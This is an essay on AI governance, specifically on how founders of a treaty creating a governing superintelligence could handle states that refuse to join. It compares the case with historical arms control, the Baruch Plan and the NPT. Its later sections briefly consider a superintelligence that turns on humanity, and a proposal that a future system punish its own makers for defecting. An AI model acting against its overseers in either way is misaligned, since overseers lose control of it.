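Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and many people hoped to put the weapon under an authority above states before anyone else built it. They expected the Soviet Union to refuse. The American government, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Albert Einstein each proposed such an authority and had to address the expected refusal. Two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, proposed another in 1958, when both countries had hydrogen bombs.

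Unlike a steward, all of these authorities would have had people in charge, but their designers faced the same difficulty as a steward's founders. They wanted to control a technology that one determined outsider could use against everybody, and they could not count on that outsider's consent.

### The Baruch Plan

The American plan grew out of a problem with inspection. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors at a national plant would have to guess what its owners intended. A government report of March 1946 proposed that countries should not run such plants. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says Robert Oppenheimer shaped the report more than anyone else. Under its proposal, an international authority would own or control every dangerous stage, from the uranium mine onwards, and countries would need its licence even for harmless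 work. According to Carnegie Endowment (2005), the advantage was that a country would clearly be breaking the rules just by having an enrichment plant.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented a tougher version to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for swift and certain punishment of any country that made a bomb, seized one of the authority's plants or ran a dangerous project without a licence. The permanent members of the Security Council could not veto these punishments, though they would keep their veto on everything else. Baruch thought a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

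The authority would also have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Baruch said it "must itself be the world's leader" in atomic knowledge, because otherwise it might not recognise misuse. This arrangement is the closest precedent for a steward, since the body policing the technology would also hold its most advanced form.

The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the controls were working and the punishments were in place. President Truman privately told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it. On 1 July, less than three weeks after the speech, the US Navy held an atomic test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

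Baruch said a lot about countries that joined and cheated, but he never explained what would happen to a country that stayed out. He wanted no veto to protect those who "violate their solemn agreements", but a country that never joined would have made no such agreement. The plan could hardly work without the Soviet Union, because the authority was supposed to control the world's uranium and thorium. If the Soviet government refused, the United States would keep its bombs.

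### The Soviet objections and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a different treaty five days after Baruch's speech. It would have banned the production, storage and use of atomic weapons and required their destruction within three months of its entry into force. Each government would then have had six months to pass its own laws punishing violations. The draft provided for no international inspectors, although the Soviet Union later offered periodic inspection of declared sites.

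Gromyko's draft declared that the ban, once in force, would bind all states, whether or not they belonged to the UN. The draft could not enter into force until every permanent member of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, had ratified it. The Soviet government, which most feared being outvoted, was therefore willing to bind countries that had not agreed, provided that it had agreed itself.

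On 24 July Gromyko told a closed UN meeting that his government could not accept the American plan. According to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), he objected to majority decisions because the majority clearly belonged to the United States. This was fair, since the Soviet Union could rely only on Poland among the twelve countries on the Commission. The Soviet Union had joined the UN on the understanding that it would have a veto, and Baruch was asking it to give up that veto on atomic energy, where it was weakest.

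Soviet leaders also feared for their economy, because an authority that owned the mines and power plants could influence where Soviet industry grew and how fast. In March 1947 Gromyko told the Security Council that his country could not count on the goodwill of the authority's majority and would not place its economy under that majority's control. The order of events added to Soviet fears, because foreign officials would survey Soviet mines and factories early on, while American bombers still had their atomic bombs.

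Baruch pressed for a vote anyway. On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, because the authority could not exist without the Soviet Union. Talks continued until 1948, when the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the plan in the Security Council. The General Assembly then endorsed the plan by 40 votes to 6, and within a year the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

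Better terms might not have changed the outcome. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb. A plan that kept the veto and disarmed America sooner would have tested Stalin's intentions better, but the American government would probably have rejected it.

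In the next American proposal, in 1953, President Eisenhower abandoned the idea of a monopoly and offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build bombs. This led to the International Atomic Energy Agency and helped prepare the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, calls the 1946 plan utopian by comparison.

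### Russell's threat of war

Russell thought Baruch's offer was generous and wanted to force the Soviet Union to accept something like it. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 1946, he proposed an international government with a monopoly on atomic bombs and all other major weapons. He wanted other countries to invite the Soviet Union to join and, if it refused, to put pressure on it, even at the risk of war. He was fairly sure that it would then agree.

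In a speech in London in December 1947, he said more bluntly that the countries that wanted to avoid atomic war should form an alliance powerful enough to tell the Soviet Union to join on the alliance's terms or be attacked. Timing mattered because he believed that a war fought while only one side had atomic bombs would be terrible, but that civilisation would survive it and emerge with a single government. He thought a war between two nuclear powers would be far worse, and he expected one sooner or later if the world stayed divided.

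Russell was less hopeful in private. In May 1948 he wrote to Walter Marseille, an American correspondent, that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. He expected them to overrun western Europe before losing, but still thought the war would be worth fighting. That November, after a talk at Westminster School, newspapers reported that he had called for an attack. He replied in *The Times* that he had urged the democracies to be ready to use force and to make this clear to the Soviet Union, not to go to war immediately.

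By the mid-1950s Russell was campaigning against nuclear weapons, and the old proposal embarrassed him. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive war a Communist invention. In 1959 John Freeman asked him about it on BBC television, and Russell said it was entirely true and that he did not repent. He still believed that the Soviet Union would have given way, but he accepted that anyone who makes such a threat must be prepared to carry it out. He said he had denied the story earlier because he had forgotten what he had written.

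Ronald Clark's 1975 biography makes that explanation hard to accept, because it shows Russell returning to the idea over several years. The philosopher Ray Perkins defends Russell on different grounds, arguing that he mostly proposed a threat meant to make war unnecessary, rather than recommending an attack. Newspapers at the time often missed this distinction. It is a weaker defence of the letter to Marseille, in which Russell no longer expected the threat to work.

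Events suggest that Russell was wrong about Stalin. The American atomic monopoly did not deter the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in June 1948, though nobody had made the explicit threat Russell wanted. American officers were also less confident than Russell of a quick victory. A secret military study of May 1949 estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people and would not by themselves make the country surrender.

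The Cuban missile crisis is better evidence for Russell. According to Van Slyck's *Peace* (1963), the United States mobilised 300,000 combat troops and 180 ships in 1962, and the Soviet Union quickly withdrew its missiles from Cuba. But in return the Soviet government got an American promise not to invade the island and a secret one to remove missiles from Turkey. It was also withdrawing weapons from another country, whereas Russell wanted it to place its own army and industry under a foreign majority, which a government would surely resist much harder.

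### Einstein's open door

Einstein wanted a world government as much as Russell did, but he would have started it without the Soviet Union if necessary. In October 1947 the magazine *United Nations World* published his open letter to the General Assembly. He asked that the world's peoples elect the Assembly directly and that it rank above the Security Council. He hoped every country would take part, but if some refused, he thought the rest should form a partial world government containing at least two-thirds of the world's major industrial and economic areas.

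Unlike Baruch, Einstein considered how a world government would look to the countries outside it, and he attached conditions meant to reassure them. They could join at any time as full equals. Their observers could attend every meeting, including the conventions that wrote the constitution. The government would be strong enough to do without military secrets, and it "must never act as an alliance against the rest of the world".

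Four leading Soviet scientists, headed by the physicist Sergei Vavilov, president of the Academy of Sciences, replied to Einstein that November in the Moscow magazine *New Times*. They argued that a world state would be a cover for domination by the big capitalist monopolies. They said the Soviet people had fought foreign armies to win their independence, and Einstein was asking them to surrender it voluntarily. They also doubted the elections he proposed, because much of humanity still lived in colonies, where they expected the governor or the army to choose the delegates.

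Vavilov and his colleagues were especially suspicious of Einstein's proposal for a partial world government. They accepted that he was no imperialist, but thought the proposal differed little from those of Americans who wanted to wreck the UN and replace it with a body that excluded the Soviet Union. They were writing under Stalin, and Vavilov's brother had died in a Soviet prison four years earlier, so their letter is better evidence of the Soviet government's view than of their own.

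In his answer, Einstein agreed with some of the Soviet scientists' criticism of capitalism and said that Soviet distrust was understandable after so many foreign attacks. But he was puzzled that people who opposed economic anarchy defended anarchy between states so passionately. Neither side had an answer to the other's main point. The scientists offered no way to prevent atomic war between sovereign states, and Einstein could not show that a government containing most of the world's industry, and therefore America's, would keep its promise never to become an alliance.

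His idea had some support in Washington. *A History of Global Governance* (2020) quotes a resolution before the House of Representatives in 1949 that would have made it an aim of American policy to develop the UN into a world federation "open to all nations". Congress never adopted it. Also in 1949, the United States and eleven other countries founded NATO, which allied the western states without creating a world government.

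### Clark and Sohn's nearly universal law

Clark and Sohn's *World Peace Through World Law* (1958) redrafts the UN Charter article by article. Baratta, in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, describes the result as a minimal world government because its only purpose was to abolish war. Countries would disarm in stages over ten years until only a UN force had weapons. An elected General Assembly would replace the Security Council as the body responsible for peace, so the veto would disappear. UN courts could try individuals who broke the disarmament rules, including heads of government.

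Clark and Sohn saw that no country would disarm while its neighbour refused to. Ayusawa's essay *World Peace Through World Law*, named after their book, gives the aim as "universal, compulsory membership". Clark's own introduction is a little more flexible. It says that a few nations might decline active membership, but must be bound as firmly as the members to abolish their armed forces and obey the organisation's laws against war. For that reason, Clark wrote, the new Charter should require ratification by "a preponderant majority of all the nations and people of the world".

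Under the third-state rule, a treaty does not bind an outside state just because most other states have joined. The size of the majority is supposed to justify binding the rest, and it does make the law more representative and leave few countries able to resist.

The existing UN Charter provides part of the missing legal basis. Under Article 108, an amendment binds every UN member once two-thirds of the members have ratified it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. A small country that voted against Clark and Sohn's Charter would already have agreed to this procedure by joining the UN. It could still leave, since the 1945 conference that wrote the UN Charter recognised that a member could withdraw if it could not accept an amendment. Some important countries were also outside the UN in 1958. The Communist government in Beijing ruled about a fifth of humanity, but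 the Nationalist government on Taiwan held China's seat.

The plan created a tribunal of fifteen people to recommend solutions to political disputes that a court could not settle. According to Baratta, a recommendation became binding if four-fifths of the Assembly supported it, and a country that disobeyed could face economic or military sanctions. Baratta thinks even a stubborn state might find such a majority hard to defy. That seems right for most countries, but less so for a nuclear power that had refused to disarm, because it would still have its weapons.

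Governments came closer to adopting the disarmament part of these plans than we might now expect. In September 1961 American and Soviet negotiators agreed on principles for general and complete disarmament, including inspection that no country could veto and a UN peace force. The two countries never turned the principles into a treaty, and a year later they nearly went to war over Cuba.

### What carries over to an AI

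Baruch's plan is the easiest of these to apply to AI. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue that governments should again consider an international monopoly, this time over AI. They think it would need less invasive monitoring than limits on everybody's projects would, though it might erode national sovereignty. A steward's founders could try to control the few suppliers of advanced chips, as Baruch wanted to control uranium.

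The comparison does not hold for theft. Baruch wanted to spread the authority's plants around the world so that no country would have them all on its territory. A government that seized one would still need up to a year to make a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that software is relatively easy to copy and steal. Thieves who copied the steward from one data centre might have a working superintelligence as soon as they found enough chips to run it. Spreading the steward among many countries would make it harder for one party to capture, but it would also make theft easier.

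Baruch also promised that the United States would eventually give up its bombs. The founders of a steward cannot make a similar promise, because the treaty's purpose is to keep a superintelligence running. Their advantage would be permanent, so a state that refused to join would have a stronger complaint than Gromyko had. The founders could reduce that advantage only by sharing control of the steward.

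A coalition that believes it has a temporary lead will find Russell's reasoning tempting. But the United States and China, the states now best placed to refuse, both have nuclear weapons. Russell's argument depended on threatening an opponent that had none, and he later said the danger was intolerable once both sides had them. The argument might regain some force if the steward could disable a rival project without killing anyone, though the holdout might still retaliate.

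Einstein's threshold could be restated as a share of the world's compute. A coalition with two-thirds of it would be hard to overtake, but it could not reach that share without the United States. His open meetings would also help, because observers from a state that refused to join could watch the founders decide what the steward is for. Showing those observers the steward's full design would be unsafe, because it might help their state build a rival. Equal votes would not be enough for a country that joined late. A parliament can repeal its old laws when new members arrive, but the founders would already have trained their aims into the steward. To be equal, a late joiner would also need the right to examine those aims and have them changed.

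Clark and Sohn would have bound non-members to disarm because one armed outsider could ruin disarmament for everyone. The same reason applies to limits on building a superintelligence, but not to the steward's other powers. Their rule would work best against a small holdout with little compute, especially if the founders could act through the UN. It would fail against a permanent member of the Security Council, which could veto the amendment.

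## Why states stay out, and what brings them in

Most treaties gain members without force. Their parties reserve some benefit for members or put outsiders at a disadvantage, then wait for governments to change their minds. Whether a steward's founders could do the same depends on why a state is refusing to join.

### Five reasons to refuse

A government may stay out because it expects to benefit from the treaty anyway, which economists call free riding. If the steward stops rogue AI projects everywhere, it also protects a country that pays no dues, admits no inspectors and leaves its own companies alone. Free riders are the easiest holdouts to win over, because they object only to the burdens of joining. MIRI expects the expense of monitoring to deter small economies in particular, and would have richer parties share it.

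Other governments intend to join but hold out for better terms. The economist Scott Barrett (2008) describes an example in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*. After the United States announced that it would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for the carbon that their forests and land absorb, and they ratified once they got it. Inducements work on such states, but each one gives the next state a reason to wait. To discourage this, founders could publish a single set of terms for joining and make them slightly worse each year.

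States that fear domination are harder to win over with material benefits. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan largely because it expected a hostile majority to control its economy. Offering a frightened government chips or medicines may increase its fear, since whoever supplies them can cut them off. Giving it a share of control might help, such as a veto over any order that affects its territory.

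A government may also stay out because it thinks the steward is unsafe and so does not want access to it. But staying out offers little protection, because a steward that turned on humanity would kill people in every country. Such a government has more reason to stop the treaty from taking effect than to stay out of it. Only evidence is likely to change its mind, perhaps years of trials that its own engineers could check.

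Finally, a state may hope to build a superintelligence first and win everything. Few states could try, but no ordinary trade benefit compares with that prize. The treaty's founders can probably do more to limit such a state's ability to build one than to persuade it not to try.

Governments often have several of these reasons and don't always admit to the main one. A state that wants better terms, for example, may say it is protecting its sovereignty. A specific offer can help tell the motives apart. If a government says it fears domination but shows no interest when offered a veto, it probably wants something else.

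### Why a treaty stops growing

Of the reasons states stay out, economists have studied free riding most. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) worked out how many states a treaty can keep as members when each is free to stay out. The numbers below only illustrate his formula.

Suppose ten similar states face a shared danger. Each can act against it by giving up 3.5 units of value, which provides every state, including itself, with 1 unit. No state will act alone, because it would give up 3.5 units to gain 1. If all ten act, each gives up 3.5 units, receives 10 and ends up 6.5 better off.

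Suppose the states can join a treaty whose members do whatever is best for them as a group. Three members would each receive 3 and give up 3.5, so they would do nothing. Four members would each gain 0.5, so they would act. If one of the four left, the other three would do nothing, and the state that left would get nothing. A coalition of four is therefore stable.

A coalition of five is not stable. Each member gains 1.5, but a member that leaves still receives 4 from the others' efforts and contributes nothing. The remaining four could threaten to stop work if the fifth leaves, but the fifth has no reason to believe them, because by stopping they would each lose the 0.5 they were still gaining. The treaty ends up with four members gaining 0.5 each and six free riders gaining 4 each.

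In Barrett's formula, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of the effort divided by its benefit to each member. Here the cost is 3.5 and the benefit is 1, so the stable number is four. In one of his examples the cost is 149 and the benefit is 1, so a treaty can hold 150 states, but each of them gains only 1. When cooperation would achieve a great deal, few states can sustain it. Barrett gets the same result when he assumes that every state keeps its promises, so cheating does not explain it.

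A penalty on outsiders could make universal membership stable. With all ten states in the treaty, a member gains 6.5, while a state that left would gain 9. If the penalty, perhaps lost trade, cut an outsider's gain by at least 2.5, no member would benefit from leaving. A reward of 2.5 for each member would work equally well if someone could provide it.

A small coalition may not be able to impose a penalty of that size. Suppose an outsider loses 0.6 for each member that stops trading with it. With four members, it loses 2.4 and is still slightly better off staying out. With five, it loses 3 and is better off joining. The treaty therefore either stalls at four members or grows to include everyone. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) similarly conclude that linking trade to a shared good produces, at best, a coordination game, in which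 each state wants to join only if enough others do.

### How well the model fits a steward

Barrett's model fits the steward's protective work fairly well, because outsiders share the protection. It fits less well where the founders can deny outsiders the benefits. Barrett excluded such cases, giving trade agreements as an example. The parties could keep the steward's medicines, scientific advice and computing for themselves. A state that valued these at 2.5 or more would join even if there were no penalty for staying out.

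Barrett also treats all states as alike, but in AI a hundred small members would not make up for the absence of the United States. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, simulated an embargo on free riders in a world with two groups of countries that differed in fuel demand and in how much environmental damage they suffered. The threat held some agreements together. In other cases it was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending partly on how unequal the countries were.

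If a state distrusts the steward, it may believe that each member's effort harms it by 1 instead of helping it. Joining would then leave it 4.5 worse off, counting its own effort and the harm it expects from that effort, so a penalty of 2.5 would not be enough to make it join.

The model does not apply to a state that expects to win alone. Barrett's outsiders want the treaty to succeed without them, but this state wants its rivals to stop so that it can overtake them. If it thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of winning a prize worth 1,000, the gamble is worth 100 on average, or forty times the penalty.

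Fear of catastrophe could lead even that state to cooperate. For example, if everyone knew that warming beyond a certain point would be disastrous, and that avoiding it required both China and the United States, each would want to act once it was confident that enough others would. According to *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, this reasoning fails when nobody is sure where the danger point is, and people in experiments are unlikely to cooperate under that uncertainty. Nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous AI, so a government can always hope that the next increase is safe.

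### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known treaty to have overcome free riding. It phases out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Parties may not trade these chemicals, or products containing them, with states outside the treaty. The original plan was to also ban trade in goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, but experts decided this was unworkable.

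Barrett thinks the trade threat was credible because the parties would gain by carrying it out. If production had moved to countries outside the treaty, the parties' own cuts would have achieved little, and a trade ban would prevent that move.

The parties used incentives as well as threats. The protocol gave developing countries easier limits at first, and a 1990 amendment set up a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover what it cost them to comply. By July 2007 the fund had received $2.27 billion.

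India had planned to expand its production of CFCs and at first resisted joining. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India joined in 1992, as its potential market shrank and the parties promised to help pay for the switch away from CFCs. The article says India already could not make deals with parties, whereas Barrett writes that the parties never had to impose the restrictions. Either way, the prospect of a closed market seems to have mattered. Membership became universal in 2009, when Timor-Leste ratified.

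But the trade threat may get too much credit. Barrett himself says the conditions were unusually favourable. Ozone loss harms every country, mainly through deaths from skin cancer, and replacing CFCs was fairly cheap. He thinks every industrial country would have wanted to ban them even if no other country did. The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to sell the substitutes, so the treaty opened a new market for them as it closed the old one. *Earth stewardship*, a paper on environmental policy, credits the trade threat only "in part".

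The Montreal Protocol's threatened trade restrictions and its payments probably mattered most to poorer countries and to anyone thinking of moving a factory. The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable penalty for staying out, and the United States never joined. But cutting greenhouse gases also costs far more than replacing CFCs, so we can't tell from comparing the two treaties how much the penalty achieved.

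A treaty creating a steward would have some of the Montreal Protocol's advantages. AI companies might profit from supplying the steward, as chemical companies profited from selling substitutes for CFCs. But countries that gave up CFCs could use other refrigerants, while countries that joined the steward would have no replacement for control over their own governments.

### Waiting for enough others

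A state may be willing to join a treaty but afraid to go first. Treaties deal with this through a threshold for entry into force, which makes each state's duties depend on enough others accepting the same duties (Barrett 2009, *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*). Before it could take effect, the Montreal Protocol required ratification by eleven countries that together made up at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

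In the ten-state example, the founders could set the threshold at six, so that no state would have to contribute anything until six had ratified. After that, each member would have at least five fellow members, enough to make staying the better choice. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than the threshold requires. He infers that the threshold usually helps willing states coordinate and does little to deter free riders.

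Making a commitment conditional on others joining also does little to persuade unwilling states. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy, on condition that other rich countries adopted it too. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax.

A ratification threshold can also give one state great power over the rest. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and thirty years after it opened for signature, several still have not. The Kyoto Protocol could not enter into force until countries responsible for 55% of rich countries' carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. Once the United States had pulled out, the protocol could hardly reach that figure without Japan, which strengthened Japan's position when it asked for concessions.

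The founding treaty would have the same difficulty. If its threshold counted only states, the steward could begin work with every major AI power outside. If it counted compute, the United States would have something close to a veto. A U.S. government that thought the steward was unsafe could use that power simply by not joining.

### Chips for members only

The main inducement to join MIRI's draft ban on superintelligence is access to compute. Under the draft, a party may keep its AI chips and continue running existing AI systems, as long as inspectors can verify what the chips are doing. Only parties may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

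Parties would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another and refuse sales to outsiders. Even a party would need unanimous approval from the Executive Council to buy the machines that make chips, because it might build up a chip industry and then leave the treaty. Companies in a non-party could still rent monitored chips inside a party's data centres, though Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties could stop this too. MIRI also proposes that parties ban imports of AI services from non-parties, so that less careful foreign firms could not undercut domestic ones.

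*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement", under which participating countries would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that fail to meet an international agency's safeguards.

Denial could work because the supply chain through TSMC and ASML is so narrow. Most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. The chips also need special fast memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Chips wear out and become obsolete within a few years, so an outsider's stock would lose value even if nobody interfered with it.

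MIRI argues that if China, the United States and their close allies all belonged to the coalition, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make leading AI chips. But China is one of the states most likely to refuse a steward. Denying China chips would slow a rival project without ruling it out, and will probably become less effective as Chinese factories improve.

Smuggling is a more immediate problem. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach the draft's training limit. By the same arithmetic, about 1,500 chips, costing just under $50 million, could complete a training run on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 in a month. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 such chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000. So a determined government could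 quite possibly smuggle in and hide enough chips for a run that the draft forbids.

A state might not be able to hide enough chips for a superintelligence, which might need a far larger and more visible site. The draft would also require tracking each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and parties would have to give two weeks' notice before moving one. This should work better for future chips than for those already sold.

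Researchers are harder to track than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, and MIRI worries that even a few who moved to a holdout could help it disproportionately. MIRI would make it illegal for people from party states to assist forbidden research anywhere, and would fund safer work for former AI developers. A holdout could still offer researchers more money or protection from arrest.

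### The price of leaving

The draft's strictest terms apply to members that withdraw. During the one-year notice period, a departing state must move its larger chip clusters and its chip-making equipment to foreign sites that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. If it later works towards superintelligence, the parties may still attack the project under Article XII.

Scher and colleagues admit that holding a state to such terms would be difficult. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and sanctions did not stop it from building nuclear weapons. They therefore mention stronger measures a treaty could include. The United States and China might install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips might need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or the parties might put important data centres in other countries,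 which could seize them if the owner withdrew.

Terms like these could discourage states from joining. A country with no chip industry has little to lose, because it would struggle to get chips outside the treaty, but a country that makes its own would be agreeing that it could never keep them if it left. The problem would be worse in a founding treaty if the steward held the switches, because governments that already feared domination by the steward would be giving it control of their computers.

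### A coalition without the great powers

MIRI expects the United States and China to lead, but another proposal begins without either. It is meant for middle powers, countries that cannot win an AI race or stop the superpowers on their own. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. The European Union and India together would just about meet both thresholds.

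Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider moved on to more dangerous research, members would escalate from targeted sanctions to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation. The planners hope membership will become more attractive as the coalition grows. Eventually either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last holdout would face the rest of the world alone. This is the same tipping point as in the ten-state example, on a larger scale. With the Netherlands and South Korea as members, the coalition would also have more power over chips than its share of GDP suggests.

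The obvious objection is that a great power would retaliate. Under the plan, all members impose each penalty at once to share the retaliation. But the United States could deal with each member separately, threatening one with tariffs, offering another a trade deal and reminding a third that American troops defend it. The planners have suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. These might hold the coalition together but would also make governments slower to join. The planners rely more on conviction, reasoning that a government will be difficult to bribe if it truly expects a superintelligence to destroy its country or leave it at a superpower's mercy.

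Great powers sometimes give way to economic threats. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on foreign steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that President George W. Bush needed in the 2004 election. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

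But steel mattered far less than superintelligence, and the Europeans were threatening a limited penalty that they could easily afford. Barrett observes that punishments usually become less credible as they get more severe. Cutting off all trade with the United States would wreck many of the members' own economies, and Washington would know it. The planners accept that a superpower that believed superintelligence was close might endure enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory. For that case, they fall back on a claimed right of self-defence.

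### Taking away the prize

If no penalty the founders can bear to impose outweighs the hope of winning alone, they might try to make winning worthless. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposed in October that states and companies publicly agree that anyone who gains an advantage by defecting from an AI agreement should suffer a punishment greater than the advantage.

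Manheim's proposed punisher is the future superintelligence. A friendly system would understand treachery, and might refuse to reward its makers or even punish them if it learned that they had broken a widely supported agreement. They could hardly hide the agreement, because it would probably be in the system's training data. An unfriendly system might not care about the agreement, but building one would have been even more foolish.

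This is one of the few proposals that addresses the size of the prize. The state with one chance in ten of winning 1,000 would no longer find the gamble attractive if it expected its own machine to take the winnings away. But the governments most likely to race are the least likely to expect this, because they are the most confident that their AI will obey them. Manheim grants that an obedient system is possible, but thinks it would be disastrous for its creators too. He claims only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally".

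The proposal is also better suited to states that break the treaty than to states that never join. The latter have broken no promise, so a fair-minded superintelligence might see no betrayal to punish. Manheim would have future systems try to enforce any broadly endorsed norm, which could cover outsiders too. But if the world had endorsed a ban on superintelligence, the founders of the governing superintelligence would be the first to break it.

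### When pressure becomes coercion

If founding states used economic pressure to make a holdout join, its consent would usually still be legally valid, because Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers only the unlawful threat or use of force. The founders could therefore treat a country very badly without breaking the law of treaties.

Pressure is easier to justify when the holdout can end it by giving up the dangerous activity. The Montreal Protocol allowed parties to trade with a non-party if they found that it was meeting the treaty's limits and had supplied the data to prove it, so a country could escape the trade restrictions without joining. The Secure Chips Agreement likewise ties exports to safeguards. Parties to the founding treaty could do the same by selling chips to any state that let trusted inspectors see how it used them. If they refused chips to a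 state that accepted inspection, they would be punishing it for declining to accept a ruler.

In the ten-state example, a penalty of 2.5 removes the advantage of free riding, but a state with a strong objection to the treaty could still accept the penalty and stay out. A penalty of 25 would leave almost no state a real choice. The middle-power plan would impose such a severe penalty only for dangerous research, where the case for it is strongest. There is no comparable reason to isolate a country that builds no advanced AI and simply prefers its own government.

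Barrett also sees a problem in who decides on penalties, and he warns that blunt trade restrictions in support of an unfair agreement would lack legitimacy and might start a trade war. When Britain brought climate change before the UN Security Council in 2007, many countries without a seat were angry because they wanted it kept in the General Assembly, where each of them had a vote. A holdout would likewise have no say in the founding treaty's penalties unless the founders gave outsiders some way to challenge them.

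Withholding a benefit can be as coercive as imposing a penalty. Suppose the steward designs a cure during a pandemic, and the parties offer it to a holdout only if that state joins the treaty. They would take away nothing the country already had. Its government would almost certainly sign, but signing would be no evidence that it had stopped fearing the steward.

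## India, Pakistan and Israel outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

About 190 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty since it opened for signature in July 1968. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three have nuclear weapons. They are the closest historical precedent for a capable state that refuses to join a treaty creating a governing superintelligence, because other governments have had decades to try rewards, sanctions and persuasion on them.

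### A line at 1 January 1967

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has since built nuclear weapons.

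Non-nuclear members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive. They also accept safeguards, under which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts their nuclear material into bombs. In return, they get a recognised right to civil nuclear energy and a promise of help with it. The nuclear members promise not to pass on weapons or help others to make them, but they do not have to admit inspectors. Article VI requires all members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and disarming, without setting a deadline.

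France and China stayed out for more than twenty years before joining in 1992. Joining required little of them, since both could keep their weapons. To join, a state that tested its first bomb after 1966 would have to give up its weapons or get the treaty's cutoff date changed. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member on the IAEA's board at the time.

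The negotiators had good reason to set a cutoff date, since otherwise any state could have earned the better terms by testing a bomb. But the date also made an existing advantage permanent unless the five recognized nuclear-weapon states chose to disarm. A founding treaty would make a similar distinction by permitting the governing superintelligence and banning all others.

### India's public and private reasons

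India lost a border war with China in 1962, and China tested its first atomic bomb two years later. Indian diplomats then pushed for a treaty that would restrain the nuclear powers as well as everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union instead produced a draft that India called discriminatory. India publicly objected that the draft let the nuclear powers keep building weapons, had no firm link to disarmament, would hamper peaceful uses of nuclear energy and imposed inspections only on states without the bomb.

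In *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'* (1968), a top-secret paper for Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, Husain admitted that India's complaint about the nuclear powers' growing arsenals was "purely tactical" and carried little conviction. He also advised against saying too much about China. If the nuclear powers thought the Chinese threat was India's main reason for refusing to join the treaty, they might offer better security guarantees, and India would lose its excuse.

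A week later, a committee of senior officials recommended that India vote for any amendment that strengthened the disarmament clauses, and then announce that it did not go far enough. *NPT@50*, an archival study by the New Delhi research institute IDSA, concludes that the government had decided to refuse the treaty before it saw the final draft, partly to keep the option of building a bomb. In June 1968 the General Assembly approved the treaty by 95 votes to 4, and India was among the 21 states that abstained, according to the IAEA record of the vote.

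India's complaint that the treaty was unequal was fair, whatever its motives, but better disarmament clauses would not have brought India in. The founders of a superintelligence treaty could likewise waste years negotiating over objections that a government chose because nobody could meet them.

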